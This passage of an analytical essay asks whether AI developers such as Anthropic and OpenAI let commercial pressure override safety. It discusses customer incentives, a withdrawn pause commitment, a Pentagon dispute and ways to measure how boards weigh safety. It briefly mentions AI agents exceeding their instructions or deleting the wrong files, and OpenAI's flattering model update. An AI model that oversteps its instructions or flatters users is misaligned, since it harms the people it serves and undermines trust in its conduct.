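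However, someone who wants to benefit humanity may not want to slow down. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a story republished by ABC News, that people in some Silicon Valley circles "really think that what they’re doing is for the good of humanity". A manager who expects AI to cure cancer may see each month of testing as a month in which patients die. In the multitask model, this manager is strongly motivated even without pay, but directs that effort to the task that the share price already rewards.

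### Which safety work customers pay for

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that safety is good for business, because companies want models they can trust. If they are right, the pressure to sell will make models safer. The argument has some support. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue models as an ordinary business risk that could bring lawsuits, higher security costs, slower sales and a loss of customers' trust.

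But business customers may have chosen Anthropic for other reasons, such as how well its models write software. And they pay for protection from harms they would suffer themselves.

| Kind of safety work | Who suffers first if it fails | Customers' reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Making answers more reliable | The customer | Strong |
| Keeping customers' data private | The customer | Strong |
| Stopping AI agents from exceeding their instructions | The customer, and sometimes outsiders | Fairly strong |
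| Refusing to help with attacks on other people | Outsiders | Weak, and refusals can annoy honest customers |
| Preventing a rare catastrophe | Nearly everyone | Very weak, since no customer's choice makes much difference |

The first three rows describe real safety work. An agent that deletes the wrong files could do serious damage at a bank and more at a power station. Work that prevents one may well prevent the other, so a developer that served only its customers would still make some progress in reducing dangers to the public.

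Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers respond quickly to what they notice. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users found less impressive than OpenAI's, but also mentions concerns about how long one of them retained data. He describes no comparable response to the Mythos 5 incident, although a single quarter with several causes is not enough to establish what customers ignored.

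Even businesses that want safety will pay only so much for it. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Kreps says Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more careful about dangerous questions, but now compete with freely available Chinese models that are likely to answer almost anything. She wonders whether the American companies will reconsider their caution.

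Customers could make more kinds of safety profitable by writing them into contracts. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when a developer weakens a promised protection, and for a way out of the contract. If a large bank could leave whenever Anthropic dropped a safeguard, Anthropic's finance chief could calculate how much revenue dropping it would put at risk. But the bank would have to care about the safeguard, and it has little reason to negotiate for protections that benefit only strangers.

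### A promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the dangers they posed. The promise set a minimum for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic still holds that position. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will take the other steps it favours for slowing the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

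The argument that one developer's pause may not reduce the total risk is hard to dismiss. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the models of two less careful rivals carry 2% each, for a total of about 5%. If Anthropic pauses, it removes its own 1%, but its customers and their money go to the rivals, who speed up, raising each one's risk to 2.5%. The total is still about 5%, and Anthropic has lost its income and influence.

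The conclusion depends on how much the rivals would speed up. If the risk from each rose to only 2.1%, the pause would cut the total from 5% to 4.2%. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that profits from going ahead has a reason to assume it is large. Each rival can use the same argument, so all three might continue even though they would be safer if they stopped together.

So the change could reflect an honest judgement about competition, or one distorted by it. Anthropic kept one relevant safeguard. Sharma reports that when a plan relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report that makes that argument. The trustees have no financial stake in the decision, but they depend on the company for most of the facts, and outsiders can't know whether their approval is a real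 check unless they reject a report at some point.

Anthropic's new arrangement is harder to judge than its old promise to stop, which anyone could in principle have caught it breaking. The decision now depends on the company's view of its rivals, so Anthropic could either stop or continue without violating the arrangement. Critics of unranked goals object to this kind of freedom.

### Decisions that cost something

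In the same month that it relaxed that promise, Anthropic refused to relax another commitment. The US Department of Defense responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. SAN reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited Amodei's refusal to remove safeguards from Anthropic's model. Anthropic sued, but a court left the label in place.

A company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to give way. Anthropic's refusal may have helped it with other customers, and with employees who would have hated to see it yield, so the net cost is uncertain, but nobody could have been sure of those benefits beforehand.

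The refusal and the weaker promise are consistent if Anthropic judges commitments by what it can achieve alone. It could keep its own model from certain uses by refusing, even if a rival accepted them, but in its view pausing would achieve little unless others paused too. A less generous reading is that Anthropic was willing to lose one customer for its principles, but not its place in the industry.

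In April 2026 Anthropic also restricted a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its ability to find flaws in software could have helped attackers. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair such flaws, and gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time. The lost revenue is hard to estimate, because the model attracted enormous publicity and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve every customer who wanted it.

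Sharma notes that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that assessments before a release may lead it to delay a model, limit access or withhold it from general use. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This may reflect how prospectuses are usually written more than anything particular to Anthropic. But shareholders who bought on that description may be surprised and annoyed if the company later makes a large sacrifice.

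Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers lost a week or a product because of the two delays that its Safety and Security Committee formally requested. The committee's chair testified that it met no resistance, but managers are likely to put up little resistance when they have little to lose.

The price of Anthropic's public offering doesn't show whether investors valued its caution, although SAN proposed that a high price would show this and settle whether safety pays. The shares sold at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, but buyers were paying for the whole company, including a business whose revenue had multiplied within a year. Isolating the value of caution would require a price for the same company without it.

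### Different legal forms, similar conduct

In a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, Lévesque compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. She finds that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their differences in law and ownership. *Coming Soon* (2026), her summary of the study, says that structures meant to balance commercial ambition with wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure". She expects the pressure to grow as the companies go public.

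If AI developers behave in much the same way whether they are governed by a trust, a foundation or an ordinary board, a new governance structure is unlikely to change their behavior much.

But three companies give little evidence about causes. Lévesque emphasises that AI developers must keep raising money to pay for training and running their models. That explains Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, whose parent already makes large profits from advertising. Google may favour financial interest simply because it is an ordinary company whose shareholders expect it to. The same result could then have two causes, and OpenAI and Anthropic might behave differently if they became rich enough to stop raising money.

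The comparison is also better at detecting effects on ordinary decisions than on rare ones. If Anthropic's trust is valuable only because it could stop one disastrous release, a study of several years without such a release would find that the trust made no difference. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without its Foundation. The Pentagon dispute is at least one case in which a developer did not put its immediate financial interest first, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's legal form influenced that decision.

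### Telling the explanations apart

Safety might lose to profit for any of three plausible reasons. If managers cannot measure safety, better tests would help. If they fear their competitors, the remedy is a rule binding every developer. If they sincerely believe that the risk is small enough to accept, better evidence about the danger would help.

The cases so far suggest different explanations. OpenAI says the flattering update was mainly a failure of measurement, while Anthropic says competition led it to weaken its promise to pause. People also sincerely disagree about the risk, and even experts with no shares in an AI company give very different estimates of it. The table shows what would help to tell these explanations apart in future cases.

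| Explanation | What records of the decision would contain | When the company would become more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Poor measurement | Good test scores, and doubts that nobody could quantify | When a reliable test shows a danger |
| Competition | An admission that the danger is serious, alongside rivals' release dates | When rivals face the same rule or fall behind |
| Sincere disagreement | Estimates of a small risk, or of benefits that outweigh it, made before anyone discussed revenue | When new evidence changes the estimates |

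In the last row, the order in which people form their views matters. An executive who estimates the risk at 0.1% in January and approves a launch in June probably believed the estimate. If the executive instead lowers it from 2% to 0.1% in the week before the launch, there may be good reasons, but somebody should ask for them.

Knowing pay terms would help to separate sincere belief from belief that happens to be profitable. If executives with large shareholdings consistently judged models to be safer than trustees and outside experts did from the same evidence, money would be a likely reason. It would not be certain, because people who think AI is safe are also more likely to start AI companies. A change over time would be stronger evidence, for instance if a director's estimates of risk fell after a large grant of shares.

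The most useful evidence would be a record of decisions that traded revenue against safety, including those in which the company chose revenue. Suppose a company accepts a delay that costs $200 million to reduce the risk of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points, but later refuses a $1 billion delay that would achieve the same reduction. Its directors have shown that they value that reduction at between $200 million and $1 billion. After a dozen such decisions, an overseer could estimate how much weight the directors give to safety, even if they had never announced one, and could ask them to explain any choice that did not fit the estimate.

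A company that published only its sacrifices would mislead outsiders, who would see the $200 million delay but not the refusal. The estimates of risk would be rough, because AI safety is hard to measure, but they would still be more informative than a statement that the board had considered every interest and struck a balance.

Some of this evidence may emerge even if the companies don't volunteer it. On 14 October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. Lévesque points out that listed companies also have stricter duties to investors under securities law, and that their shareholders can campaign for change. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to defeat most such campaigns, but a company usually has to reply in writing to a shareholder proposal. Anthropic would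 find it hard to reply with a statement of values if a proposal asked how many releases it had delayed, for how long and at what cost.
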